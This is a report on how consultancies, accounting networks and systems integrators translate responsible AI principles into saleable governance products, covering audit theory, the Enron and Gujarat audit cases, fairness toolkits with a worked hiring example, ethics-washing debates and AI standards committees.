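# How consultancies and systems integrators shape what counts as responsible AI in practice

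## The firms involved and what an audit industry does

Responsible AI is a loose name for the policies, checks and documents with which an organisation tries to show that its use of artificial intelligence is fair, safe and under human control. Governments, companies and international bodies have published many lists of principles for it, but a company can apply a principle such as "AI should be transparent" only after someone has turned it into a procedure, a measure and a document. Large companies often hire a firm to do this, and the meaning of the principle usually changes at least slightly in the process. This report calls the whole process, including the changes in meaning, *translation*. The firms then sell *governance products*, which are paid services, software tools, certificates or reports meant to show that a client manages its AI responsibly.

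Three kinds of firm sell responsible AI services. The Big Four (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC) are networks of accounting firms that audit most large listed companies and also sell tax services and advice. Strategy consultancies such as McKinsey, Boston Consulting Group and Bain advise senior managers but do not audit accounts. Systems integrators such as Accenture, Capgemini, IBM Consulting, Infosys and TCS build IT systems, connect them to the client's existing ones, and often operate them for years.

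The boundaries between these trades have shifted considerably. Accenture grew out of the consulting side of Arthur Andersen, an accounting firm that no longer practises. Capgemini bought EY's consulting business in 2000, and IBM bought PwC's in 2002. Both accounting networks later rebuilt their consulting businesses. Deloitte now installs software much as an integrator does, and the strategy consultancies employ their own engineers.

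It therefore helps to ask what a firm is doing for a particular client. Suppose a hospital wants software that ranks patients on a waiting list. A firm may advise the hospital by drafting the policy on when staff can override the ranking. It may build the system, which means connecting the software to patient records and setting it up. Or it may assess the result and give a conclusion that others will rely on. Nothing about the work itself prevents one firm from doing all three for the same hospital. But a firm that assesses what it built is judging its own work, and a firm that hopes to win the building contract has a reason to assess leniently.

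Standards bodies classify assessments by the assessor's relationship to what is being assessed. A hospital that checks its own software is carrying out a first-party assessment. A second-party assessment is done by someone with a user's interest, such as a hospital that inspects a supplier before buying. In a third-party assessment, the assessor is neither the supplier nor a user. These categories don't depend on who pays the assessor. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that in the markets for third-party audits in financial accounting, food safety, timber and carbon offsets, the audited firm chooses the auditor, pays it and receives its report. Large online platforms in the European Union now buy their compulsory audits on much the same terms.

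### What an assurance report promises

Accountants have the most developed vocabulary for how sure an assessor is. *Assurance* means a professional's stated conclusion about a claim, and the main international standard for assurance outside ordinary financial audits is ISAE 3000. According to IAS Plus' *IAASB issues standard on a broad range of assurance engagements* (2013), a notice on a news site that Deloitte runs, the revised version covers subjects such as sustainability reports and statements on the effectiveness of internal control. This breadth lets an accounting firm apply its method to almost any subject for which someone can write down criteria.

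The practitioner gives a conclusion at one of two levels of assurance. For *reasonable assurance*, as the *2009 Auditing Handbook A005 Glossary* (2009) defines it, the practitioner reduces the risk of a wrong conclusion "to an acceptably low level" and then states positively that, in their opinion, the claim is fairly stated. This takes about as much work as a financial audit. For *limited assurance*, the practitioner does less work and phrases the conclusion negatively, saying that nothing came to their attention to suggest that the claim is wrong.

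Limited assurance covers a wide range. FRAS Canada's *What is the difference between reasonable and limited assurance?*, an explanation from the Canadian standard-setters, puts the lower end just above the point where the reader's confidence rises by an amount "clearly more than inconsequential", and the upper end just below reasonable assurance. Two reports can end with the same sentence even though the practitioners did very different amounts of work. The practitioner therefore has to summarise the procedures in the report, and a reader who skips that summary learns little about how much assurance the report provides.

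A *certificate* is a certification body's formal statement that an organisation or product meets a published standard. It has no graded level of confidence.

At either level, assurance covers only the claim being assessed. Suppose the hospital's managers claim that they operated the controls described in their policy. Reasonable assurance on that claim gives good grounds to believe that the controls operated, but no grounds to believe that the software ranked patients fairly, unless the claim included fairness and somebody had set criteria for it. Assessors seem to examine controls more often than outcomes, and there is a well-known theory of why.

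### Michael Power's audit society

From the early 1980s, audits in Britain spread from company accounts to hospitals, teaching, technology, the environment and value for money in public services. In *The Audit Society*, first published in 1997, Michael Power, a professor of accounting at the London School of Economics, traced this growth to political demands for accountability and control (Power, 1999).

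Demand for audits starts with a lack of trust. A government that runs a service itself can watch it, at least in theory. Once it hands the service to agencies and contractors, it may not be willing to take their word for what they do, and an audit gives it another way of knowing. In Power's account, though, the audit only shifts trust to the auditor, whom most readers of the report cannot check either.

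Next, the organisation changes so that somebody can audit it. Good teaching and good nursing do not automatically produce records, so the school or hospital writes down objectives, chooses indicators, keeps records of meetings and appoints people to look after the records. Power calls this making things auditable. It is the part of the theory most relevant to AI, because managers, consultants and auditors together produce the facts that an audit relies on, rather than auditors simply finding them. Whatever is hard to record tends to be overlooked.

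An auditor cannot re-examine every transaction in a large company, so financial auditors long ago began testing the system of internal control and checking only a small sample of transactions. Power saw the same practice spread to other fields, with quality inspectors examining the quality system and environmental auditors the environmental management system. He called this "the control of control". It is cheaper than direct inspection and often sensible, but a well-documented system can still produce bad results.

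In a later book, *Organized Uncertainty* (2007), Power extended the argument to risk management. Companies had treated internal control as a private, rather dull matter for accountants. From the 1990s, regulators began to rely on it and boards had to describe it in public, a change Power described as organisations being turned inside out. Uncertainties of every kind, including threats to reputation, became "risks" once a company gave them an owner, a category and a place in a register. Power warned that people who expect blame will protect the record of how they handled a risk, sometimes at the expense of handling it.

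Audit may colonise an organisation, so that staff come to value what the indicators measure. Alternatively, a small office may produce the audit documents while everyone else carries on as before. This second outcome is an instance of *decoupling*, a gap between an organisation's formal procedures and what it does. The sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan described such gaps in 1977, arguing that organisations adopt structures that outsiders expect of them and protect their daily work from those structures. Decoupling can happen without fraud, because the people who write the policy may sincerely believe in it but have no influence on the people who do the work.

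Power's evidence for this theory was largely British and interpretive. *Twenty-five years of the audit society* (Power, 2024) takes up three criticisms of his earlier book: it leaned too heavily on the UK, it tended to "sample on the dependent variable" (choosing cases where auditing had already taken hold and not comparing them with cases where it had not), and it offered no mechanism to explain why auditing persists. The second criticism is the most damaging to using the theory as a forecast, because we can't learn how common hollow audits are by studying only hollow audits.

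More than twenty years after the book, Power (2019) proposed a mechanism in *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society*. His model centres on the audit trail, the chain of records linking what people do to the accounts given of it. In this model, leaving such a trail helps to create the conditions for more auditing. Power also softens his earlier verdict, arguing that auditing may subvert what an organisation values but may also add to it. Which effect occurs in a given industry is an empirical question, and other industries provide some evidence on it.

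### ISO 14001 and the certified system

ISO 14001 is a nearly pure case of checking the system. It is an environmental *management system standard*, which means it covers how an organisation runs its processes. To earn the certificate, a company must identify how its activities affect the environment, set objectives, assign responsibilities, audit itself and have senior managers review the results. The standard sets no limit on emissions. By the mid-2010s, more than 300,000 organisations held the certificate.

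Research on whether certification does any good is mixed. Among the favourable evidence, *Greener standards, cleaner production?* (2025) reports that greater adoption of ISO 14001 is associated with lower energy intensity, lower greenhouse gas emissions and more reliance on renewable energy. The study uses dynamic system GMM, a statistical method for data that follow the same units over time, to try to account for the possibility that past performance drives both certification and later results. How well it does so depends on the model's assumptions, but the finding is hard to reconcile with the idea that certification is only paperwork.

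By contrast, Ferron Vilchez (2016) analysed 1,961 manufacturing facilities, each with more than 50 employees, and found that firms were more likely to adopt the standard the more symbolic their environmental behaviour was. Symbolic behaviour here means, roughly, green gestures without matching improvement. *The Impact of Environmental Certification on Internationalisation*, a study of the Portuguese market, describes a similar split in the wider literature, where some work treats the standard as a cause of cleaner practice and other work finds that companies adopt it for their reputation.

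These results are compatible, because one concerns what accompanies adoption on average and the other concerns which firms adopt. A standard can attract firms that mostly want the badge and still lead some adopters to use less energy. Neither study assigned certificates at random, so neither can fully separate the effect of the certificate from the character of the companies that seek it. The average is not much help to a buyer judging a single certified supplier. The certificate shows that the supplier has a system in place, but the supplier could be one that mostly wanted the badge or one that the standard led to use less energy.

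ISO 14001 has a second problem that better auditing would not fix. A company may follow every procedure and pollute as before, because the procedures were never closely tied to the pollution. This differs from decoupling, where people ignore the procedures. An honest auditor can catch decoupling, but will pass a useless procedure if everyone follows it.

### Enron, Andersen and the limits on selling advice

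The energy company Enron, then the seventh largest publicly traded corporation in the United States, declared bankruptcy on 2 December 2001. Its outside auditor was Arthur Andersen, one of five global accounting networks at the time. According to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *The Role of the Board of Directors in Enron's Collapse* (2002), Andersen also did internal auditing and consulting for Enron, a combination that Enron called "an integrated audit". In 2000 Enron paid Andersen about $52 million, roughly $27 million for consulting and $25 million for auditing. Andersen earned part of its consulting money by helping to design the off-the-books partnerships and hedges that made Enron's finances look healthier than they were, and its auditors then had to judge the result.

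Enron's directors saw this as an advantage. Robert Jaedicke, who chaired the audit committee, thought it useful to have Andersen help design the most complex transactions from the start. The committee formally reviewed Andersen's independence every year, and its members told investigators that there had never been a sign of trouble. Meanwhile, Andersen had removed a senior partner, Carl Bass, from an oversight role on the account at Enron's request. At a hearing, Senator Susan Collins asked Jaedicke whether an auditor had ever admitted to being too close to management. Jaedicke said no, and added, "They would not last very long if they did that." The committee's annual reviews are a clear example of what Power meant by ritual.

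According to a FindLaw commentary, Arthur Levitt, then chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, argued two years before the scandal that auditing and consulting were incompatible. Accounting firms had learned during the 1990s that consulting was often more profitable than auditing, and they fought the proposal hard. The SEC's rules of November 2000 prohibited many such services, but with exceptions and qualifications.

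After Enron, Congress went further. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of July 2002 forbids a firm to sell certain services to a listed company whose accounts it audits, among them bookkeeping, the design of financial information systems and outsourced internal audit. The SEC's *Strengthening the Commission's Requirements Regarding Auditor Independence*, the 2003 rule that put these provisions into effect, fills in the rest:

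- The client's audit committee must approve in advance any other service that the auditor sells to the company.
- The two most senior partners on an audit must rotate off after five years.
- If a member of the audit team takes a senior financial post at the client, the firm generally cannot audit that client until a one-year cooling-off period has passed.
- An audit partner may not earn pay for selling the client services other than audit and related work.

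Arthur Andersen collapsed before it could work under these rules. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Arthur Andersen LLP v. United States* (2005) recounts that the firm told employees to destroy documents as Enron's difficulties became public, and that a jury convicted it for doing so. The Court unanimously reversed the conviction because the jury instructions had misstated how culpable the firm had to be. Perkins Coie (2005) noted that the Court avoided directly judging the conduct itself. By then Andersen had lost its clients, and the five major audit networks had become four.

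The Act removed a real conflict of interest, but only for the auditors of listed companies' accounts. If Deloitte does not audit a company's books, the Act does not prevent it from advising that company on a computer system, building the system and then assessing it, although the accounting profession's own ethics codes may. Strategy consultancies and systems integrators audit no accounts, so the Act's limits on auditors do not apply to them. The Act also left a second conflict in place, because audited companies still pay their auditors. Even if Andersen had sold Enron no advice, it would still have had a $25 million audit fee to lose.

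### What changed when plants stopped choosing their auditors

Duflo and colleagues wrote in 2013 that they knew of no enacted reform, in any field, that had fundamentally changed the incentives of third-party auditors. They tested such a reform with the pollution regulator in Gujarat, a heavily industrial state in western India.

Since 1996 Gujarat had required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit. The plant hired and paid the auditor, who visited for about a day in each of three seasons, took air and water samples and reported to the plant and the regulator. The rules were strict on paper and already included licensing and a form of rotation. Audit teams needed relevant degrees and fresh certification every two years, no firm could audit a plant for more than three years running, and an auditor who filed false reports could lose the right to practise.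 Yet plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant would have cost around 40,000, which suggests that auditors often skipped the measurements.

The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat during 2009 and 2010. For a randomly chosen 233 of them, the researchers changed four things. They assigned each plant an auditor at random, whom the plant had to accept. They paid auditors from a central pool, at a flat 45,000 rupees. Staff from independent engineering colleges went back unannounced to repeat 20% of the readings, usually about ten days after the audit visit. In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched the repeat ones, ranging from 35,000 rupees for the least accurate quarter to 52,500 for the more accurate half.

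The measures reinforce one another. Higher pay alone would not have stopped plants from bribing their auditors. Repeat visits alone would have done little while plants still chose their auditors, because a reputation for leniency would have kept attracting business. Random assignment at the old price would have left auditors without the money to take samples.

Toward the end of the study, the researchers sent the same colleges to take repeat readings at plants still under the old system. For particulates in boiler chimneys, auditors had reported 93% of these plants as within the legal limit, but the repeat readings put 59% above it. Auditors had placed 73% of their readings between three quarters of the limit and the limit itself, a range that contained only 19% of the repeat readings. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as compliant.

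Under the new rules, false reports of compliance fell by about 80% but did not disappear. For particulates, 39% of audit readings were still in that suspicious band, compared with 14% of repeat readings. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time (15 of 34 in the second year), and they reported more pollution under the new rules than under the old ones. This makes it difficult to attribute the old results to a few dishonest firms.

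The treated plants also polluted less. A survey about six months after the last audits found that their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of the other plants. Most of the reduction came from water pollution and from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group also increased the estimated effect. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, the effect fell to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations, though they gave reasons to think those readings were real. Plants had reason to worry about honest reports, because the regulator had cut off the utilities of about a tenth of them in the year before the experiment.

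This experiment is the best evidence available on whether it matters who pays the auditor, but it has limits. The researchers introduced the four changes together, so they could not isolate the effect of each. Reported pollution jumped just when auditors began to be paid for accuracy, which suggests that the money mattered, but the researchers did not randomise that step. They also warned that the result might not carry over to other sectors. One feature that other sectors may lack is that a second team can sample the same chimney ten days later and get a comparable reading. Whether a claim that software is fair or safe can be checked in a similar way depends on what the assessor measured and what record is left.

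### The survival test

The *survival test*, devised for this reference rather than taken from the literature, applies that question to any governance product. A concern survives translation if an offering names it, attaches a procedure or measure to it, and leaves evidence that an outsider could check. An outsider is anyone other than the client and the firm it hired, including a regulator.

A textile plant that discharges dirty water into a river and seeks an ISO 14001 certificate can list the discharge among its environmental effects, set a target for it, train the staff and check progress every year. That meets two of the conditions. But a farmer downstream who asks for proof may get a certificate and a policy statement, neither of which need contain any readings from the outlet. Unless the plant chooses to publish more information, the concern fails the last condition, even if everyone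 at the plant is conscientious and the water is getting cleaner.

Now suppose the same plant falls under the Gujarat audit rules. The audit report has to cover biochemical oxygen demand, a measure of how much oxygen the waste will draw out of the river. The auditor samples the final outlet by a standard method. The figure goes to the regulator, who can send someone else to sample again, so the audit still addresses the original concern.

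It would also have survived before the experiment, when many of the figures were false. A claim passes the survival test if someone who checked could find out whether it is true, even if it is false or nobody has checked. In Gujarat, checking was possible for more than a decade before anyone examined the readings systematically.

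## From ethical principles to saleable toolkits, 2016–2021

Companies, governments, universities and campaign groups began to issue ethical principles for AI in large numbers in 2016. *Operationalising AI ethics* (Morley, Kinsey and colleagues, 2021) reports that by mid-2019 there were more than 80 public guides but very few ways of checking whether anyone followed them. Consulting firms offered to supply the missing procedures. Three international documents show roughly what those procedures would have had to cover.

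### What the principles asked for

In May 2019 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, adopted the first intergovernmental standard on AI, the *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence*. It contains five principles for everyone who builds or runs AI systems and five recommendations for governments, and is not legally binding. The preamble includes the phrase "turning AI trustworthiness into a competitive parameter in the global marketplace", so the governments evidently hoped from the start that companies would compete on trustworthiness. In 2024 they revised the text to take account of generative AI. They added passages on misinformation, misuse, environmental sustainability and people's ability to override, repair or retire a system that behaves in unwanted ways. They also expanded the passages on traceability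 and risk management and moved them under accountability.

In April 2019 an expert group appointed by the European Commission published guidelines with seven requirements for trustworthy AI. The Commission's web page on them, *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), records that the group also wrote a list of questions for checking each requirement. Organisations tested the list in the second half of 2019, and in July 2020 the group published the final version, a self-assessment checklist called ALTAI. The guidelines were broader than most corporate codes. PANELFIT's *Societal and environmental well-being* reproduces a passage that includes the wider society, other sentient beings and the environment among the stakeholders, and expresses the hope that AI will also benefit future generations.

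UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, followed in November 2021 with a Recommendation that its 193 member states adopted. It contains ten principles and, unusually, policy chapters on subjects such as labour, gender, culture and ecosystems.

| Concern | OECD (2019, revised 2024) | EU expert group (2019) | UNESCO (2021) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness | Non-discrimination, equality, diversity, social justice | No unfair bias; access regardless of disability | Non-discrimination and fair access to AI's benefits |
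| Transparency | Plain information that lets people understand and challenge an output | Traceable decisions; explanations suited to the person | Transparency and explainability suited to the context |
| Privacy | Privacy and data protection | Privacy, data quality and lawful access to data | Privacy throughout a system's life |
| Safety and security | Safe in normal use and foreseeable misuse; can be overridden or retired | Resilient and accurate, with a fallback plan | Prevention of harm and of weakness to attack |
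| Human control | Human agency and oversight | Human oversight of each system | Human oversight; no life-and-death decisions left to AI |
| Accountability | Traceability and continuous risk management | Auditability and redress | Impact assessment, audit and due diligence |
| Work | Labour rights; a fair transition for workers | Effects on jobs and skills | A policy chapter on the economy and labour |
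| Inequality | Less economic, social and gender inequality | Benefit to all human beings | Gaps between countries; a chapter on gender |
| Environment | Protection of nature; sustainability | Sustainable AI; regard for other living beings | A founding value and a policy chapter |
| Democracy and information | Democratic values; action on misinformation | Effects on society and democracy | A chapter on communication and information |

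A company can check a single system for unfairness, leaks of personal data or security holes. Inequality and the state of public debate depend on thousands of systems and many other factors, so even a conscientious company would struggle to measure its own effect on them. The OECD also gave governments the main responsibility for helping workers through job losses, so a consultancy working for a bank has no obvious buyer for that service.

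### What the firms sold

Accenture presented a fairness tool at CogX, an AI conference in London, in June 2018. According to Axios' *New tools are making artificial intelligence more fair* (2018), Rumman Chowdhury, who led the firm's responsible AI work, had developed it with help from a study group at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science. The tool was part of a larger package of ethics services for machine learning.

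The user begins by marking some variables as sensitive, for example gender or race. Deleting those variables from a model is rarely enough, because other inputs can stand in for them. Insurance Journal (2018) gave the example of a postcode that closely tracks race. Accenture's tool therefore measured *mutual information*, the amount by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another:

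I(X;Y) = Σ p(x,y) log₂ [ p(x,y) / (p(x) p(y)) ]

Here p is a probability, and the sum runs over every combination of values. In a town with two ethnic groups of equal size and two postcodes of equal size, the mutual information is 1 bit if each postcode contains only one group, because knowing a resident's postcode then tells you their group. It is about 0.28 bits if each postcode is 80% one group and 20% the other, and zero if both are evenly mixed.

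The tool then removed the shared part from the input, as Chowdhury explained in CRN's *Accenture Working On 'AI Fairness Tool'*, and a chart showed how much accuracy the model lost. The tool also checked whether the model made errors at the same rate for different groups. Accenture called this "predictive parity", but statisticians usually use that term to mean that a positive result is equally likely to be correct in every group. An imperfect model generally cannot meet both conditions if the groups differ in how often the predicted outcome actually occurs, so a client needed to know which one the tool checked.

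The client made the moral choices. In *Auditing algorithms for bias*, Chowdhury and Mulani (2018) explained that users had to define the sensitive variables and acceptable error rates, and decide how much accuracy to give up for fairness. This was more honest than promising a neutral answer, but it let a client leave out an awkward variable. The tool worked best on models that sort people into categories, and it needed variables with fixed values. According to Accenture's *Algorithmic Fairness* (2020), the firm had piloted it with Allied Irish Banks, which took a multidisciplinary approach. Clients received charts, a comparison of error rates and adjusted inputs, all of which they could keep private.

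IBM gave away much of its code. In 2018 it released AI Fairness 360, a free library of fairness measures and correction methods. De Laat (2021), in *Companies Committed to Responsible AI*, judged it more developed than the equivalents from Google and Microsoft. The library implemented most of about ten correction techniques, which a developer could apply to the training data, the training process or the finished model's outputs. IBM published similar libraries for explaining models and for defending them against attack. Its researchers also proposed *factsheets*, in which the supplier of an AI service would state how it had trained and tested the models. IBM sold Watson OpenScale, a service that monitored models in use and raised an alert when their accuracy or fairness fell. De Laat observed that free code can become a de facto standard and attract customers to a company's commercial products.

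The accounting networks sold something closer to their existing trade. In 2019 PwC launched its Responsible AI Toolkit, a collection of frameworks, software and procedures covering governance, ethics and regulation, explainability, security and bias. A company could start with a free online questionnaire about its practices, and PwC's consultants would then adapt the rest of the toolkit to its needs. KPMG's AI in Control, also from 2019, assessed clients' algorithms against a list of controls and included monitoring software that drew on IBM's OpenScale. EY's Trusted AI platform, from the same year, gave clients a risk score based on a web questionnaire about a system's technical design, the people it affected and the controls around it. Deloitte's Trustworthy AI framework of 2020 was the least like a product. It set out six qualities, including fairness, privacy and reliability, and clients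 paid consultants to review their policies and systems under those headings. None of the four networks had a separate heading for jobs or the environment.

### The practitioners' case

In 2020, Accenture argued that ethical principles are necessary but have value only when a company puts them into practice. It said this requires compulsory internal controls, tools for managing the process and an audit trail.

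The controls follow a model from design to daily use. Developers answer structured questions about the data and the model, and an independent reviewer signs off the answers before work continues. A model needs formal approval to go live, and the company keeps the code, the answers, the approvers' names and details of the training data. Software then monitors the model for changes that could introduce bias. Accenture gave the example of a hospital diagnostic tool that suits a young population but gradually fails patients as the area ages. When someone trades accuracy for fairness, the company records who made the decision, when and why, in case a customer or regulator later challenges it.

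This is a practical answer to people who think principles are empty, and it is almost exactly what Michael Power meant by making things auditable. A regulator who obtained such a file could learn a lot from it, but an outsider without the legal power to demand it would see none of it.

Accenture also argued for good governance on commercial grounds, saying it helps a company expand its use of AI. In its research, 87% of companies were struggling to get full value from their AI projects and move them beyond the trial stage, while companies that scaled AI strategically reported nearly three times the return of those running isolated trials. This comparison cannot establish that governance caused the higher returns, because companies that scale AI well may be better run in general.

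Accenture limited the case to trust, fairness and privacy, and explicitly set aside deliberate harm, such as autonomous weapons. It listed job losses among the ethical questions companies face, but the controls it described concern data, models and approvals, and none of them measures the effect on jobs. Accenture also recommended that companies start from consultancies' ready-made catalogues of questions, which come with typical answers, and adapt the questions to their own situation. A developer short of time could adapt the typical answers rather than work through the questions.

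### Turning fairness into a number

Chowdhury told the Center for Data Innovation that Accenture's definition of fairness drew on legal precedent about *disparate impact*, the doctrine that a rule that looks neutral may still discriminate through its effects. US law also provides a simple way to measure these effects. The following example uses invented figures to show how a consultant's report might apply the principle of fairness.

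A company uses software to decide which job applicants to interview. It selects 180 of the 600 men who apply (30%) and 90 of the 400 women (22.5%). Dividing the lower selection rate by the higher gives 0.75. The software therefore fails the four-fifths rule, which US federal agencies adopted in 1978 and under which a ratio below 0.80 generally counts as evidence that a selection procedure works against a group.

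The OECD lists fairness alongside dignity, equality and social justice, so by comparing two groups at one stage of hiring, the company has already left out much of the principle. It can compare only groups for which it has data, so if the application form doesn't ask about disability, it can't calculate a ratio for disabled applicants. The comparison also excludes people who saw the advertisement and decided not to apply.

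The developers now change the model's inputs and retrain it. They cannot give women a lower pass mark, because US law has prohibited that in employment tests since 1991. The new version still selects 180 men but selects 96 women. The women's selection rate is 24%, the ratio is 24 / 30 = 0.80, and the software passes.

US agencies intended the four-fifths rule as a rough guide to which selection procedures deserve a closer look. They may still find discrimination when the ratio between groups' selection rates is above 0.80, and may disregard a lower ratio when the numbers are small. But a developer using a fairness tool can easily treat 0.80 as the target.

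Selection rates also don't measure whether the software chose the right people. Suppose 30% of each group could do the job well, or 180 men and 120 women, and the software selects 135 of those men and 60 of those women. A capable man has a 75% chance of an interview and a capable woman a 50% chance, even though the ratio of selection rates is acceptable. The six women added by the correction might all be unsuitable, in which case it did nothing for the capable women it was supposed to help. A tool that compares error rates, as Accenture's did, could reveal this gap, but only if the company knew which applicants could do the job, and it seldom finds out how the people it rejected would have performed.

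The company might also check for age discrimination, and here the result looks perfect:

| Age | Men selected | Women selected | All selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 40 | 60 of 300 (20%) | 78 of 200 (39%) | 138 of 500 (27.6%) |
| 40 and over | 120 of 300 (40%) | 18 of 200 (9%) | 138 of 500 (27.6%) |
| All ages | 180 of 600 (30%) | 96 of 400 (24%) | 276 of 1,000 (27.6%) |

The ratio is 0.80 for sex and 1.00 for age, so the software passes both tests. Yet it selects 9% of women aged 40 and over, compared with 40% of men in that age group.

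Finally, the consultancy writes its report. A regulator or anyone else outside the company can repeat the arithmetic and notice the result for older women only if the report includes the full table, not just the two ratios. New York City later required some employers to publish a similar calculation for their hiring tools. Even the full table would not show a rejected applicant why the software turned her down, or address whether the company should use software for this decision.

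The exercise is still useful because it replaces a statement that the company valued fairness, which no one could have proved wrong, with a claim about selection rates that someone could check. But it is a problem if the company then describes that claim as fairness.

### How companies used the tools

Almost every tool of this period was for a company to use on itself. In *Putting AI ethics to work* (2021), Jacqui Ayling and Adriane Chapman collected 169 documents on AI ethics and discarded those that offered only principles or discussion. That left 39 practical tools. They classified 16 as impact assessments, which predict a system's effects before use, 16 as audits, which examine work already under way, and seven as technical or design tools. They then compared the tools with established practice in environmental protection, privacy, finance and engineering. (The lead researcher had trained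 as an auditor of environmental management systems, the field of ISO 14001.)

Only five of the 39 tools provided for outside involvement, through verification or a public record such as a register or incident database. All 16 impact assessments used a checklist or questionnaire. Environmental assessments often measure conditions before a project starts so that later changes can be identified, but only one of the AI assessments did so. None examined a system's whole life cycle, which would have captured its use of energy and materials. Developers and product managers applied the tools and senior managers used the results, while users and affected groups had almost no part.

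Ayling and Chapman gathered only public documents in English, so they could not see what consultancies kept for paying clients. Those private versions may have been more thorough, but outsiders cannot use a confidential assessment to check a company's claims.

Morley and colleagues collected 54 survey responses from practitioners and conducted six interviews. About 91% of respondents thought it very important to design AI products ethically. When asked which principles their companies claimed to follow, respondents most often chose privacy and security (41%) and least often chose autonomy and solidarity (7%). The researchers attribute the difference to data protection law, which already forced companies to spend money on privacy, and to the difficulty staff had justifying spending on the other principles without a clear return.

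Only 6% of respondents, about three people, had used an external ethics audit. The survey was small, was shared through social media and mailing lists, and drew heavily on start-ups, which can seldom afford audits, so the percentages are a poor guide to the industry. Several of the researchers also worked at Digital Catapult, a British innovation agency with its own ethics framework, so they had some stake in the demand for such tools. The interviews are perhaps more informative. One practitioner said of doing the right thing that "we just don't know what that is or how to do it".

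De Laat asked whether companies that had publicly committed to AI principles acted on them. He searched the web for evidence on 24 companies that built their own AI, including IBM, Accenture and McKinsey's analytics arm, QuantumBlack. Fourteen had announced no concrete governance measures, and half had produced neither training materials nor software. Google, Microsoft and IBM had done far more than the rest. Accenture had taken "some first steps" with its fairness tool and some educational material.

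His figures also show which principles received engineering work. All 19 companies with their own written principles mentioned fairness, and 18 mentioned transparency. Sixteen named broader aims, such as benefiting society or respecting human rights, more than the 13 that mentioned privacy. But the software he catalogued dealt with fairness, explainability, security, privacy and record-keeping, partly because those were the categories in which he looked for tools. Even so, the pattern fits what others found. In *Seeing Like a Toolkit* (2022), Richmond Wong, Michael Madaio and Nick Merrill examined 27 ethics toolkits and identified a mismatch between the work the toolkits described and the support they gave for it. According to a summary from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, most concentrated on technical work with models, even where they presented fairness as both a social and a technical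 problem. People without technical skills were supposed to "raise concerns" or "provide input", with little guidance on how.

Explainability tools can serve a different purpose from the principle behind them. The OECD wanted the people affected by a decision to be able to understand and challenge it. In research that de Laat cites, companies that used explanation software overwhelmingly used it to let their own engineers check models for mistakes, and the people affected received no explanations. In another study he cites, most of the data scientists who tried two such tools did not properly understand them. Some trusted the output too readily, and others stopped using it.

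### Ethics washing

Critics called the gap between talk and practice *ethics washing*, which is modelled on "greenwashing" and means adopting the appearance of ethical behaviour for self-interested reasons. The best-known accusation came from Thomas Metzinger, a German philosopher and one of the 52 members of the European Commission's expert group. In slides for the European Parliament, he complained that industry had dominated the group's guidelines and that the "red lines", uses of AI that the group would have ruled out altogether, had disappeared (Metzinger, 2019). In a newspaper article the next month he wrote that "industry organizes and cultivates ethical debates to buy time", words that the mathematician Olle Häggström endorsed on his blog (Häggström, 2019). In extracts from the article in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *"Ethics washing" made in Europe*, Metzinger calls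 the guidelines the best in the world on the subject but objects that they are deliberately vague and ignore long-term risks.

The accusation combines two claims that need different evidence. The first is that companies used ethics to delay regulation. De Laat thinks that some may have hoped to do this, but that it did not work. From mid-2018 Microsoft, IBM and Google publicly accepted that regulation was coming, and in April 2021 the European Commission proposed a law on AI. Voluntary ethics therefore did not prevent regulation altogether, but we can't tell from this whether the law would have come sooner, or been stricter, if companies had published fewer principles.

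The other claim is that technical tools divert attention from harder questions. The legal scholar Julia Powles and the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum wrote in 2018 that the aim is always to fix AI systems, "never to use a different system or no system at all". The hiring example partly supports this, since every step improves the software and none involves asking whether to abandon it. Jaana Parviainen argues in *Big Tech's Capitalization of AI Ethics* that technology companies pay universities for ethics research and gain a reputation for virtue in return, which may leave academics less willing to criticise the business itself. Parviainen's examples are companies such as Google and Facebook, and the argument does not fully apply to consultancies. Accenture and PwC were selling ethics to clients, which gave them a reason to want rules that would increase demand.

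Defenders reply that principles without tools change nothing. *A Typology of AI Ethics Tools, Methods and Research*, a 2019 review of 425 sources, describes how researchers translate abstract principles into concrete system requirements in stages, removing some vagueness at each one. De Laat argues that this can help ethical debate. Once engineers had turned several meanings of fairness into measures, people could see that the measures conflicted and argue about which should apply. He concludes that the charge of mere ethics washing does not fit Google, Microsoft and IBM, but leaves the question open for the companies that had published nothing. He could not determine whether any company's products had become more responsible, because companies did not report such results. His conclusion also doesn't cover the Big Four, which were not in his sample.

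De Laat is right that these tools were more than decoration. A company that measured selection rates by sex could discover discrimination it would otherwise have missed. But, as critics pointed out, the client decided which groups to compare, which measure to use and whether anyone else would see the result, and until 2021 hardly any law on AI required it to decide differently. Several practitioners whom Morley and colleagues interviewed said they did not want another framework and would prefer enforceable standards, as long as these told them what to do.

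## Who sits on the committees that write AI standards

Two committees write most of the formal standards for AI. SC 42 belongs to ISO and the IEC, the international standards bodies in Geneva. JTC 21 belongs to their European counterparts, CEN and CENELEC, which set it up in June 2021. Consultants who sit on either committee help write standards that their firms may later sell advice on or use to assess clients.

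### How a standard is made

The committees' members are national standards bodies, such as AFNOR in France, BSI in Britain and DIN in Germany, so companies cannot join directly. An expert usually joins a national body first, often for a fee, and then its *mirror committee*, which follows the work abroad and agrees the country's position on it. The national body can then nominate the expert to its delegation or to a working group. The working groups write the text and the full committee takes the key decisions, according to *Ongoing and past projects*, a guide from ANEC, the European consumer organisation for standards.

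JTC 21 has five working groups, on strategy, operational matters such as risk management, engineering, societal questions and cybersecurity. Each draft has an editor, who maintains the text and adds the agreed changes. The group's convenor judges when the members have reached consensus, which in standards work means that no important interest keeps up its opposition on a substantial point. It does not require unanimity or involve counting votes. Someone who can attend every meeting and keep objecting therefore probably has more influence than someone who can come twice a year.

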